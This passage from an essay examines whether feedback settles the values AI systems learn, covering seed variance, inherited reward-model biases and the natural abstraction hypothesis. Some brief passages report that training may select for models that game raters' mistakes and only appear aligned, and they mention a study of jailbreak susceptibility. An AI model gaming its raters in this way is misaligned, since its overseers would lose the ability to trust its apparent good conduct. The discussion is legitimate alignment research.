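Evidence from other models also suggests that pretraining plays a large role. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combines seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, and attributes 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised to the pretraining seed. The variation remained when fine-tuning started from the point at which each of 266 pretraining runs had reached the same held-out loss, within 0.005. These base models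 were therefore equal-fit models themselves, and differences in how well they predicted text do not explain their different results after fine-tuning.

The same work also tested whether some starting weights are better than others. It paired the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from every seed. A seed's original score was almost useless for predicting how its starting weights would do with another data order, or how its data order would do with other weights. With only one run per combination, chance may have hidden a weak relationship. Still, developers probably can't find one lucky set of starting weights and keep reusing it.

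*Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Across eight pretraining seeds, many benchmark scores varied widely while the usual measure of how well a model predicts text stayed fairly stable. The scores still varied when only the starting weights changed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares which requests 150 small language models refuse. These refusal patterns correlate at 0.98 between models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed and at 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds.

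The share of variation that comes from pretraining therefore differs between tests. It was modest in the test of BERT's grammar and very large in some of the others. None of the tests covered judgments about what is worth wanting.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They examined ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then ranked possible answers by the score each reward model gave them.

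To measure values from these rankings, Christian and colleagues used two lists of words compiled by psychologists. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". When ranking words as answers to what the best thing is, the Llama-based reward models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The differences were medium-sized, 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

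The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, whereas a reward model that merely gave high scores to the word "freedom" would do so for both questions. Christian and colleagues also used a word list for five moral concerns. The pattern for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so those three differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Gemma-based reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based ones had 3.67 and 2.33. The top answer could also differ. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had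 made both with the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference, starting with the chat models on which developers had built such reward models. A chat model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The Llama model ranked agency words higher by probability, while the Gemma model ranked communion words higher. The pretrained versions, from before any chat training, had the same pattern.

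A second method treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning turns a model π₁ into a model π₂ whose probabilities are proportional to π₁(y|x)·exp(β·r(x, y)), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β)·log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + C(x),

where C(x) is once again a constant that cannot affect the ranking of answers to one prompt. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained Llama that way.

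The formula has a practical flaw. If one model gives a junk word a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the ratio is a thousand, yet neither model would ever produce the word. So Christian and colleagues weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q)·(log q − log p), where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's.

A word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 scores 0.35, and the junk word now scores almost zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten.

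In a comparison of small versions of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 vocabulary entries that the two families share. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models.

### How much preference data it takes to shrink the gap

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma chat model with 2 billion, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in how the two reward models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start and narrowed as both moved towards the middle. The Gemma-based model came to score words like "choice" more highly, and the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages"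 more highly. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap did not close.

Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. They conclude that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the data mattered little.

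That figure is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with both others remained after about 100,000 comparisons. Another group trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between those too. That group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's biases too. Christian and colleagues' method may also have slowed the change, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might close the gap with less data, but they did not test this.

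Llama and Gemma come from different companies and differ in their training text, design and later training, so the gap between them also doesn't measure the effect of a new random seed. The controlled runs show that such differences can survive identical feedback, which is the part of the inference that the objection denied. The T5 experiment is still the best evidence of how the seed alone affects preferences.

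The result also doesn't refute everything in the objection. "Freedom" and "Love" are both sensible answers, and people disagree about which is better. Nothing in the result resembles the model with weights (−4, 5), and it would be valuable if pretraining reliably removed such extremes. But two sensible readings can still conflict over an unprecedented option, such as a way of living that gives people far more independence and far fewer close ties. The feedback that both reward models learned from might contain no comparison that would settle the conflict.

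Later training can matter more than the reward-model results imply, depending on its form. *Value Drifts* (2025) fine-tuned models on example conversations, then trained them further on two popular datasets of human preferences between answers. The second stage hardly changed the models' stances on topics such as abortion, whichever of three training methods was used. So a developer can influence a model's values after pretraining, but in this case the influence came mostly from the example conversations.

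Fine-tuning also seems to have less effect on questions it doesn't cover. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured weaker preferences in an 8-billion-parameter model on questions outside its fine-tuning data than on those within it. If that holds generally, the base model may have the most influence on unprecedented options.

### Agreement that comes from a common ancestor

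A shared base model therefore moves much of the arbitrary choice from fine-tuning to pretraining, where it is harder to notice. A developer who fine-tunes one base model with ten seeds can measure how far the ten results differ, but anything they all inherited from the base model will look like a stable finding. To detect it, the developer would need a second run of the same pretraining, which most developers who build on a public base model don't have. Pretraining each of the 25 BERTs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and BERT was already a small model in 2021.

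Agreement among the fine-tuned copies is also poor evidence that they are right. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 fine-tuned BERTs on 9,815 sentence pairs similar to their training data, and all 100 got the same 526 wrong. Some of those pairs probably had bad labels, but others needed ordinary knowledge, such as how long a forearm is.

Agreement about values that reward models inherit from a shared base model could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation. The six Llama-based reward models came from five developers who used different methods, but the comparison with Gemma shows that part of their agreement about freedom came from the base model. Someone who looked only at those six might conclude that five separate attempts to learn human preferences had produced similar results. If every developer had started from Llama, the comparison with Gemma would not have been possible.

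## Whether human values are concepts that any capable model would learn

Llama and Gemma were pretrained separately, yet both represent freedom and love well enough to rank them. Similar training text might explain this, or some concepts may be so useful for prediction that every capable model learns them. If human values are among those concepts, separate training runs would learn the same values, and the random seed would have little effect on which values a model learns.

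John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, most human concepts are natural abstractions, which summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and a wide range of learners converge on roughly the same summaries.

### What the concept of a tree summarises

A tree consists of a huge number of molecules, but their exact positions hardly matter to someone across the field. The molecules do affect distant things, but the random motion of the air in between drowns out their individual effects. Only much simpler information gets through, such as that there is an oak about ten metres tall. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth counts a concept as natural if it summarises everything about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, and if the exact meaning of "far away" makes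 little difference.

A learner with unlimited computing power could predict a forest molecule by molecule, without the concept of a tree. Real learners can't handle that much information, so they need short summaries that are useful for many predictions. Wentworth expects different learners to end up with similar summaries because noise removes the same details for all of them. He points to neural networks that learned to predict images without labels and still developed a neuron, or a simple combination of a few neurons, that responds to trees. This happened across various network designs and datasets.

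The hypothesis also implies that natural concepts are discrete, with few usable concepts between them. In the two-weight model of friendship, the feedback allows every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1. If felt friendship and real friendship are natural concepts and arbitrary mixtures of them are not, a learner that scores lives by one natural concept would end at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and not at any of the infinitely many other pairs, such as (−4, 5). The two remaining candidates would still disagree completely about the life with false friends.

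### Natural latents

The later, formal version of the hypothesis is in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. The two models make the same predictions about everything the agents can observe, but they may explain the observations with different latents, which are quantities that an agent infers without observing them directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers. Alice's and Bob's models are an idealised pair of equal-fit models, so the paper addresses when equal-fit models must share a concept.

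Alice's latent must meet two conditions. Mediation means that, given the latent, the separate parts of the observations carry no further information about each other. Redundancy means that the latent can still be worked out when one part of the observations is missing. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Once the bias is known, the morning's flips don't help predict the afternoon's, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias, usually to within about 0.03. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent. The parity of the total number of heads (whether it is odd or even) is not a natural latent, because it can't be determined if a single flip is missing.

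The exact case with two observations, X1 and X2, has a short proof. Alice's latent A is redundant, so she can compute it from either observation: A = f(X1) = g(X2). Bob's latent B mediates, so X1 and X2 are independent given B, and so are f(X1) and g(X2). But f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. A therefore has only one possible value given B, which makes it a function of B even if Bob has never considered A. The post that presents *Natural Latents* adds the converse, that Alice has this guarantee for every latent Bob might use only if her own latent is natural.

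The friendship example shows that a concept can be natural in the world so far and still have no settled meaning in a case where its usual signs disagree. If felt and real friendship always match in the data, their common value is a natural latent, because either feature reveals it and neither adds anything once the value is known. By the theorem, Alice and Bob must then share it. However, Alice may read the value from how people feel while Bob reads it from how their friends behave, so on the life (1, 0) Alice's reading is 1 and Bob's is 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the kind of data on which the two agents agree.

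Another difficulty is that real models that fit equally well make only approximately the same predictions, even on familiar data. According to a comment on the *Natural Latents* post, the theorems don't always hold under approximate agreement, though one version does. Nobody has shown that any human value meets the two conditions, either.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth had earlier used the informal version to argue that ordinary training might produce an aligned system without any special technique. His argument begins with a perfect physical simulation of some people. The simulation would predict their behavior and contain their values, but a developer could not use it to tell an AI system what to pursue without knowing which part of it contained those values.

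The same problem arises for trees, but trained networks represent trees in a simple form that researchers can find. Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural concept just as "tree" is, and that humans have values roughly the way trees have branching patterns. In both cases, the property is part of the information that the concept summarises. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

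The next step relies on feedback, but any data about what people want are only a proxy for their values, since ratings also reflect things like how confident an answer sounds. With enough precise data, a system would score best by modelling the rating process, including its mistakes. Wentworth hopes that the data are too noisy for that, so that a system that already represents human values could score well by using that representation. The data would have to be good enough to indicate values rather than some other concept, but too poor to reveal the details of the rating process. He warns that it may not be possible to meet both conditions, and he gives the step a 10–20% chance of success if the system has a simple representation of values.

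Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7–14%. Wentworth's overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when the first aligned system would have to help align its successors. His figures imply a 30% chance that the system lacks a representation of human values, and a 56–63% chance that it has one but feedback doesn't lead it to use it. He expects the second step to fail mainly because training selects for a system that looks as though it does what people want.

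Underspecification helps in this argument, because human values belong to F* only while the feedback is too noisy to distinguish them from the rating process. More exact feedback of the same kind would remove them from F*. Pretraining is then supposed to make the model more likely to learn values than the rating process. The failures Wentworth expects also need not vary with the seed. If modelling the raters' mistakes improves the score, every run will tend to do it, just as every reward model in the T5 ensemble rewarded news summaries without numbers. His low estimate is therefore little evidence that separate runs would extend values differently.

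### Shortcuts and natural concepts

The hypothesis could undermine the inference from classifiers because the classifiers went wrong by relying on accidents of their training data. The surgical ink, for instance, predicted cancer in one collection of photographs but predicts very little elsewhere. A model trained only on those photographs could learn to rely on the ink as easily as on the shape of the lesion. But a concept of cancer would be far more useful than the ink to a model that had to predict a great deal about skin, disease and treatment.

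If values are like cancer in this respect, the second premise of the inference would be true but harmless, because training would rarely produce the models that generalize from the feedback in strange ways.

The BERT experiment casts doubt on this. The concept of who did what to whom is among the most natural in language, and it matters throughout BERT's pretraining text, yet most of the fine-tuned runs relied on word overlap. Fine-tuning can apparently favour a shortcut even when a better concept is useful in pretraining. However, BERT was small and may have represented the concept too weakly for fine-tuning to draw on it.

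There is also a dispute about why learners converge when they do. They may share concepts because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera would not form a concept of blue by looking, whereas an otherwise identical system with a colour camera would. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that learners with very different senses still arrive at many of the same concepts. For example, people who are both deaf and blind can learn to understand speech by feeling the speaker's face and throat. And a learner that has to predict somebody who cares about the colour blue has a use for the concept even if it cannot see colours. Similarly, a language model has a use for concepts of human values because it has to predict text by people who hold those values.

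This dispute matters less for comparing training runs with different random seeds than for comparing humans with machines. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same data, design and objective, so they should converge if similar learners do. But if they converge because of these similarities, their agreement is no assurance that they have learned the concept that people have.

### Measuring whether representations converge

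Evidence on the natural abstraction hypothesis comes from comparing the representations inside trained models. A network's representation of an input is the long list of numbers it turns that input into. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. In both hypotheses, the explanation for this convergence is the structure of the world.

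The numbers in two models' representations can't be compared one by one, because the lists differ in length and their order is arbitrary. Researchers therefore compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. The usual test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model receives the pictures, a language model receives the captions, and two kinds of measure then show how far the models agree:

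- **Neighbour overlap** takes each picture or caption, finds its ten nearest neighbours in each model, and counts how many the models have in common. Random pairing would give about 1%.
- **Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, compares the whole table of similarities between inputs, so it also depends on how near or far apart the inputs are. Its highest value is 1.

Raw CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. When pictures and captions are paired at random, its average is √(p·q)/(m − 1), where m is the number of inputs and p and q measure how many dimensions each representation effectively uses. With 1,024 inputs, two representations with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 each would score about 0.39. Larger models can therefore score higher without being more similar, if their representations use more dimensions. Larger models also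 have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score across all pairs of layers, one from each model. With more pairs to choose from, the highest score is more likely to be high by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffled the inputs of one model many times, recomputed the best match each time, and set a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

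(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the raw score s is below τ.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between raw CKA and the language model's performance was 0.86. After calibration it fell to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only in these local relationships.

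### Whether the correction caused the result

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues replied that the correction itself may remove the trend in CKA. The threshold for a best match depends on the highest chance level among all pairs of layers, which may come from a different pair than the best real score. If the highest chance level grows faster than the real score, calibration can reverse the order of two models. For example, if a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.1 and a larger one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4, their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.33.

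Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models in four families of language models.

| Family of language models | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in the Pythia family, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would lower it by at least 0.10. In that family, the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

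Even the local convergence that Gröger and colleagues still find rests on limited evidence and depends on choices of method. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. On LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, which they had not expected. Preprocessing can matter as much as calibration. For BLOOMZ models at mid depth, dropping the step that clips extreme values changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

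You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They find that models agree on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, but agree less when the distances must also match. Their global measure connects all the inputs through the shortest possible network of links for each model, then counts the links that two models share. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

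### Agreement between seeds

Comparing vision models with language models is a hard test of convergence, but comparisons between models of the same kind are more relevant to the inference about human values. Shi and colleagues included four pairs of 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in their random seed, and measured neighbour overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images. A larger set contains closer neighbours, so overlap on it requires agreement about finer distinctions.

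The median overlap in neighbours between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%, which is still about fourteen times chance on the largest set. Overlap between the Pythia models hardly fell. Their median slope implies a relative drop of about 4% over the whole range, compared with nearly 60% for pairs of vision models. At least for captions, models that differ only in their seed seem to agree as well on fine distinctions as on coarse ones.

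In a simpler network, the seed can still matter however much data there is. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. The part that reconstructs the input can undo any stretching of the compressed representation, so the outputs stay the same. The data therefore never determine the amount of stretching, which under plain gradient descent depends on the starting weights, like d in the two-weight model. With finite training sets of any size, none of 48 pairs of runs met the standard for agreement on either CKA or neighbours. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made agreement reliable from about 4,000 training examples.

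Real networks were more consistent. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours at the last stage even without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

### What convergence would mean for value concepts

None of these tests used judgments about values, so they bear only indirectly on the inference. If the whole layout of representations converged across models, the distance between an unprecedented option and any given familiar one would be about the same in each model. A value learned from familiar cases, such as a direction from worse lives to better ones, could then extend to the new option in much the same way in each model.

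Local convergence would help less. Two models might agree that the life with false friends most resembles the life of someone whose partner hides an affair, yet disagree about how close either is to a life that people call good. Their agreement helps when a new option closely resembles familiar cases. An unprecedented option may not, and then even the cases nearest to it are weak evidence of its value.

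Even identical representations would not guarantee the same scores. The ten reward heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained all read the same frozen representation but gave different scores, though more training might have reduced the differences. A score also depends on how much weight a model gives to each part of its representation.

### Evolved values and reflective concepts

Human values may not form a single concept that a model could learn. Evolution produced a collection of drives and rules of thumb, each of which helped our ancestors reproduce in some situation, and such a collection seems unlikely to be a natural abstraction. Wentworth replies that trees are also a messy product of evolution, but "tree" is still a natural abstraction because it summarises the details that matter at a distance.

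The reply that any capable model would learn human values works better for familiar cases than for new ones. What people want affects what they buy, build and write, so a model needs a good summary of people's wants to predict these things. But how people would judge a life that nobody has led or imagined has affected almost nothing so far, so a summary can omit it and still predict past behavior just as well.

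Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, has a different reason for doubt. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most of their disagreement comes from Yudkowsky rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis were badly wrong, Wentworth writes, AI systems could not faithfully represent human values or even the meaning of an instruction, and it would be reasonable to estimate a 99% chance of doom. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at 10–20%.

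Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping. He would not be surprised if an AI system had a concept of electrons much like ours. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI system to which effort means nothing might instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. He counts human values among the heavily reflective concepts.

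Other commenters answer that a learner can treat such concepts as facts about people. Someone who met an intelligent alien species could learn what it finds easy without finding the same things easy. Lucius Bushnaq extends this to what people would value if they were more consistent and thought harder. People often try to describe such values and mostly fail. He argues that a system would predict their attempts better if it knew what they were trying to describe, just as knowing the right answer helps to predict students' mistakes. Another commenter objects that neither what people think they want nor what they would endorse on reflection is coherent enough to extend far beyond human circumstances. If so, even a perfect model of people would contain no single answer for some unprecedented options.

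Yudkowsky's objection is also more about differences between human and machine concepts than about differences between training runs with different random seeds. Two such runs might learn the same alien version of a value, and they would then agree about an unprecedented option and both be wrong by human standards.

### Several natural concepts close together

Even if every relevant concept is natural, the feedback still has to single out one of them. When people rate a chatbot's answers, their ratings are evidence about what is good for them, what they approve of, what they say they want and what they choose in practice. Each of these helps predict human behaviour, so a capable model probably represents them all. These concepts coincide in most familiar cases but differ in others, such as a comforting falsehood that a person will never discover.

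The overlap makes it hard to say which concept a model has learned. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental representation. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it could represent "dog or horse in poor light" and always be right. Knowing what causes the state doesn't settle which it represents. Similarly, a model's internal state that responds both to good outcomes and to outcomes that merely look good could be a fallible detector of good outcomes or an accurate detector of both.

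Landau and Keren argue that similarity between models can't settle such questions, since two models may organise their inputs in the same way without it being clear what either represents. They favour theories on which a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it. On these theories, a developer would need to trace what happens inside a model after the state occurs, as well as list the inputs that produce it.

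People who share a concept can also disagree about how it applies to new cases. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of a couple who had both a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest might say that they were never married, while someone else would say that they were. Both apply the concept of marriage in the same way to almost every couple, but they weigh religion, law and custom differently.

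Weights of this kind are a problem for the hypothesis because the balance between two values can vary continuously even if each value is a distinct natural concept. The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models probably had similar concepts of freedom and love but ranked them differently. Giving real friendship a weight of 0.7 and felt friendship 0.3 is as sensible as the reverse. If people care about both, the candidates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) become plausible again, although (−4, 5) still seems excluded.

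### Representing a value and acting on it

A model can represent what people value without being guided by it, as a con artist does. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters represent human values and whether those representations influence the models' choices. For each of ten values, such as equality, curiosity and courage, they trained a probe, which is a simple formula that estimates the strength of a concept from a model's internal activity. The training passages discussed the value in the abstract, and GPT-4o had scored each word's relevance to it.

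The probes also worked on concrete stories. For example, the curiosity probe generally responded more strongly to stories about curiosity than to those about the other values. The probes could also identify the matching value in the reasoning behind decisions. All six models showed this pattern, which supports the claim that networks trained mainly for prediction form simple representations of values. But because GPT-4o supplied the labels for every probe, the results don't show how closely the six models' own concepts match.

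Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or weakened a value by adding a multiple of its probe direction to the model's activity. This changed the models' judgments about whether a story involved the value and their choices between two actions, such as searching for treasure or returning home safely. It had no clear effect on whether they judged an abstract passage relevant to the value. This may be because the models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages, whereas Zhang and colleagues had removed the clearest cases from the concrete tests.

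The experiment shows that amplifying a representation of a value can influence a model's decisions. It does not show how much weight the representation has in ordinary use. A model that recognises both curiosity and discipline in a story still has to favour one when they conflict, and the feedback may not determine which.

Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably direct a system towards any goal its builders intend, even if the system has a suitable concept, and Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He has more hope of finding the right concept inside a trained model and making the system's own planning aim at it. That would avoid relying on feedback that can't distinguish between similar concepts, but someone would have to recognise the right one. *Alignment By Default* acknowledges that this could be difficult even if the representation were visible, because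 nobody yet knows what kind of mathematical object human values are.

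## Whether known values determine values for new options

The labels in a classifier's training data are separate facts, so one photograph showing a dog doesn't explain why another shows a boat. But a person's values often explain one another. Someone who wants to stay healthy has a reason to want clean water, and the same reason applies to water filters that nobody has invented yet. If most values follow from others like this, feedback on familiar options could constrain the values of new ones much more tightly than labels constrain a classifier's behavior on new inputs.

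De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that known values do determine values for new options. He begins with the "value generalization problem": people care about far more outcomes than they have reacted to, so an AI system that learns from their behaviour has to predict how they value the rest. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had occasion to show this by running away from one. Statistics can sometimes fill the gap, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, but there are no statistics on an outcome that has never occurred. The problem grows with the system's abilities. A program that picks songs only needs to know how people value songs, whereas a very powerful system would also need to predict how they value far-fetched catastrophes.

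Yet people make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin. He is still confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values health and scorpions threaten it.

### Intrinsic and instrumental value

An outcome has instrumental value for someone if it helps bring about something else they want, and intrinsic value if they want it for itself. De Font-Reaulx connects the two by quoting David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but who can give no further reason for hating pain.

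De Font-Reaulx puts this into a formula for the total value V that a person gives to an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and the sum covers the outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on that o makes more or less likely. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of each one:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | o) + V(not x)·P(not x | o)] − [V(x)·P(x | not o) + V(not x)·P(not x | not o)]

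P(x | o) is how likely the person thinks x is if o happens, so the first bracket is the expected value with o and the second is the expected value without it. The probabilities should reflect only what o would cause. For example, if careful people get vaccinated more often and also wash their hands more, the benefits of handwashing shouldn't count toward the value of the vaccine.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes vaccination would cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. Her expected value is −10 × 0.1 = −1 with vaccination and −10 × 0.4 = −4 without it, so the impact of vaccination is −1 − (−4) = +3. If she sees no intrinsic value in being vaccinated, +3 is also its total value. Under the same assumption, vaccination is worth nothing to someone already immune, because both expected values are 0.

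An observer can also reason backwards from what a person does to why she does it. Someone who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values avoiding the flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that the usual methods for inferring values from behaviour miss the second step, because they record how much a person values each outcome but not why. A system built that way might infer that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated. It would then offer her shots after she became immune, and it would have no basis for predicting that she wants to avoid people with the flu.

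Inferring values this way requires knowing what Miriam believes. A value of +3 could also mean that she rates the flu at only −5 but thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.7 to 0.1. Both accounts predict that she gets the shot, but they imply different values for a cure. If Miriam wrongly thinks the vaccine is useless, it is worth 0 by her own probabilities but +3 by accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should act on what people want or on what they would want if they knew the facts. Two systems could attribute the same intrinsic values to Miriam and still treat a new drug differently because they handle her false beliefs differently.

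### How values are connected in trained models

De Font-Reaulx's proposal is theoretical, and an AI system trained on feedback may not connect values as people do. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured some of these connections in language models in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and trained separate copies of four base models (two from the Olmo family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family) on one value each. They then tested how each copy's choices had changed in scenarios where two values conflicted.

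Training a model on one value also changed how closely it followed others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes (rank correlation 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activity when applying each value predicted them better (0.45). So a language model's values are not independent of each other either, but their connections are hard to guess from the wording. This does not refute de Font-Reaulx, because one value can serve another without resembling it, as avoiding scorpions serves health.

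Liu and colleagues also found that different models grouped the values in much the same way. The patterns of similarity among values had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. This gives some support to the idea that values are natural abstractions, but it does not show how much each value counts.

### Two goods that have always come together

The formula explains instrumental values in terms of intrinsic ones, which it leaves unexplained. A system has to learn each intrinsic value r from evidence, and familiar options may not provide enough.

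A person might value both making discoveries and the feeling of having made one. In every option this person has judged, the two occurred together, like the two features in the earlier friendship example. Model A gives the feeling an intrinsic value of 8 and the discovery 2, and Model B reverses these values. The absence of either is worth 0. Suppose the person now has a 10% chance of both making a discovery and having that feeling. The table shows how the two models score four options using the same formula and beliefs.

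| Option | Chance of the feeling | Chance of a real discovery | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better research job | 10% → 30% | 10% → 30% | +2 | +2 |
| A fire that ends the research | 10% → 0% | 10% → 0% | −1 | −1 |
| A simulation that always produces the feeling but leaves no time for research | 10% → 100% | 10% → 0% | +7 | +1 |
| A machine that makes discoveries nobody hears about | 10% → 0% | 10% → 100% | +1 | +7 |

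Model A scores the simulation higher than the job, and Model B does the reverse. For any option, their scores differ by 6 times the gap between how much the option changes the chance of the feeling and how much it changes the chance of a discovery. That gap is zero for every familiar option, so no amount of feedback on familiar options would show which model is right.

The same reasoning covers any number of goods. We can describe each option by how much it changes the chance of each intrinsic good. If the changes from a new option are a weighted sum of the changes from familiar ones, its score is the same weighted sum of their scores, and all models of this kind that fit equally well agree on it. Otherwise, these models can give it any score, unless something else limits the weights they give the goods. De Font-Reaulx's method therefore works best for people who have few intrinsic values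 and have faced many different trade-offs between them. He thinks human values look more complex than they are, but his formula doesn't limit how many of them are intrinsic.

In real life, some goods that usually occur together do occur separately. Scientists sometimes celebrate a discovery that turns out to be a mistake, and their dismay when they find out suggests that they wanted more than the feeling of discovery. But learning of the mistake also ends that feeling, so Model A predicts dismay too. The most informative case would be a scientist who never learns of the mistake, but that scientist would have no reason to feel dismay.

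### Catastrophes and attractive new options

People easily predict each other's attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened, and De Font-Reaulx sees this as good news for AI safety. Such catastrophes would destroy things people care about more fundamentally, so a system that can infer one value from another should also predict that people want to avoid them.

The fire in the table removes the feeling and the discovery together, so its score depends only on the sum of their values, which the familiar options already determine. Even a disaster that damaged one good more than the other would get a negative score from any model that gave both goods a positive value. So a system can recognise many catastrophes without knowing how people weigh one good against another, though it would need those weights to decide which of two catastrophes is worse.

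A new option that improved everything at once would be easy to judge. But new technology often makes it possible to have one good without the others that used to come with it, as the simulation does. Whether such an option is an improvement depends on the relative weights of those goods, which past choices did not settle.

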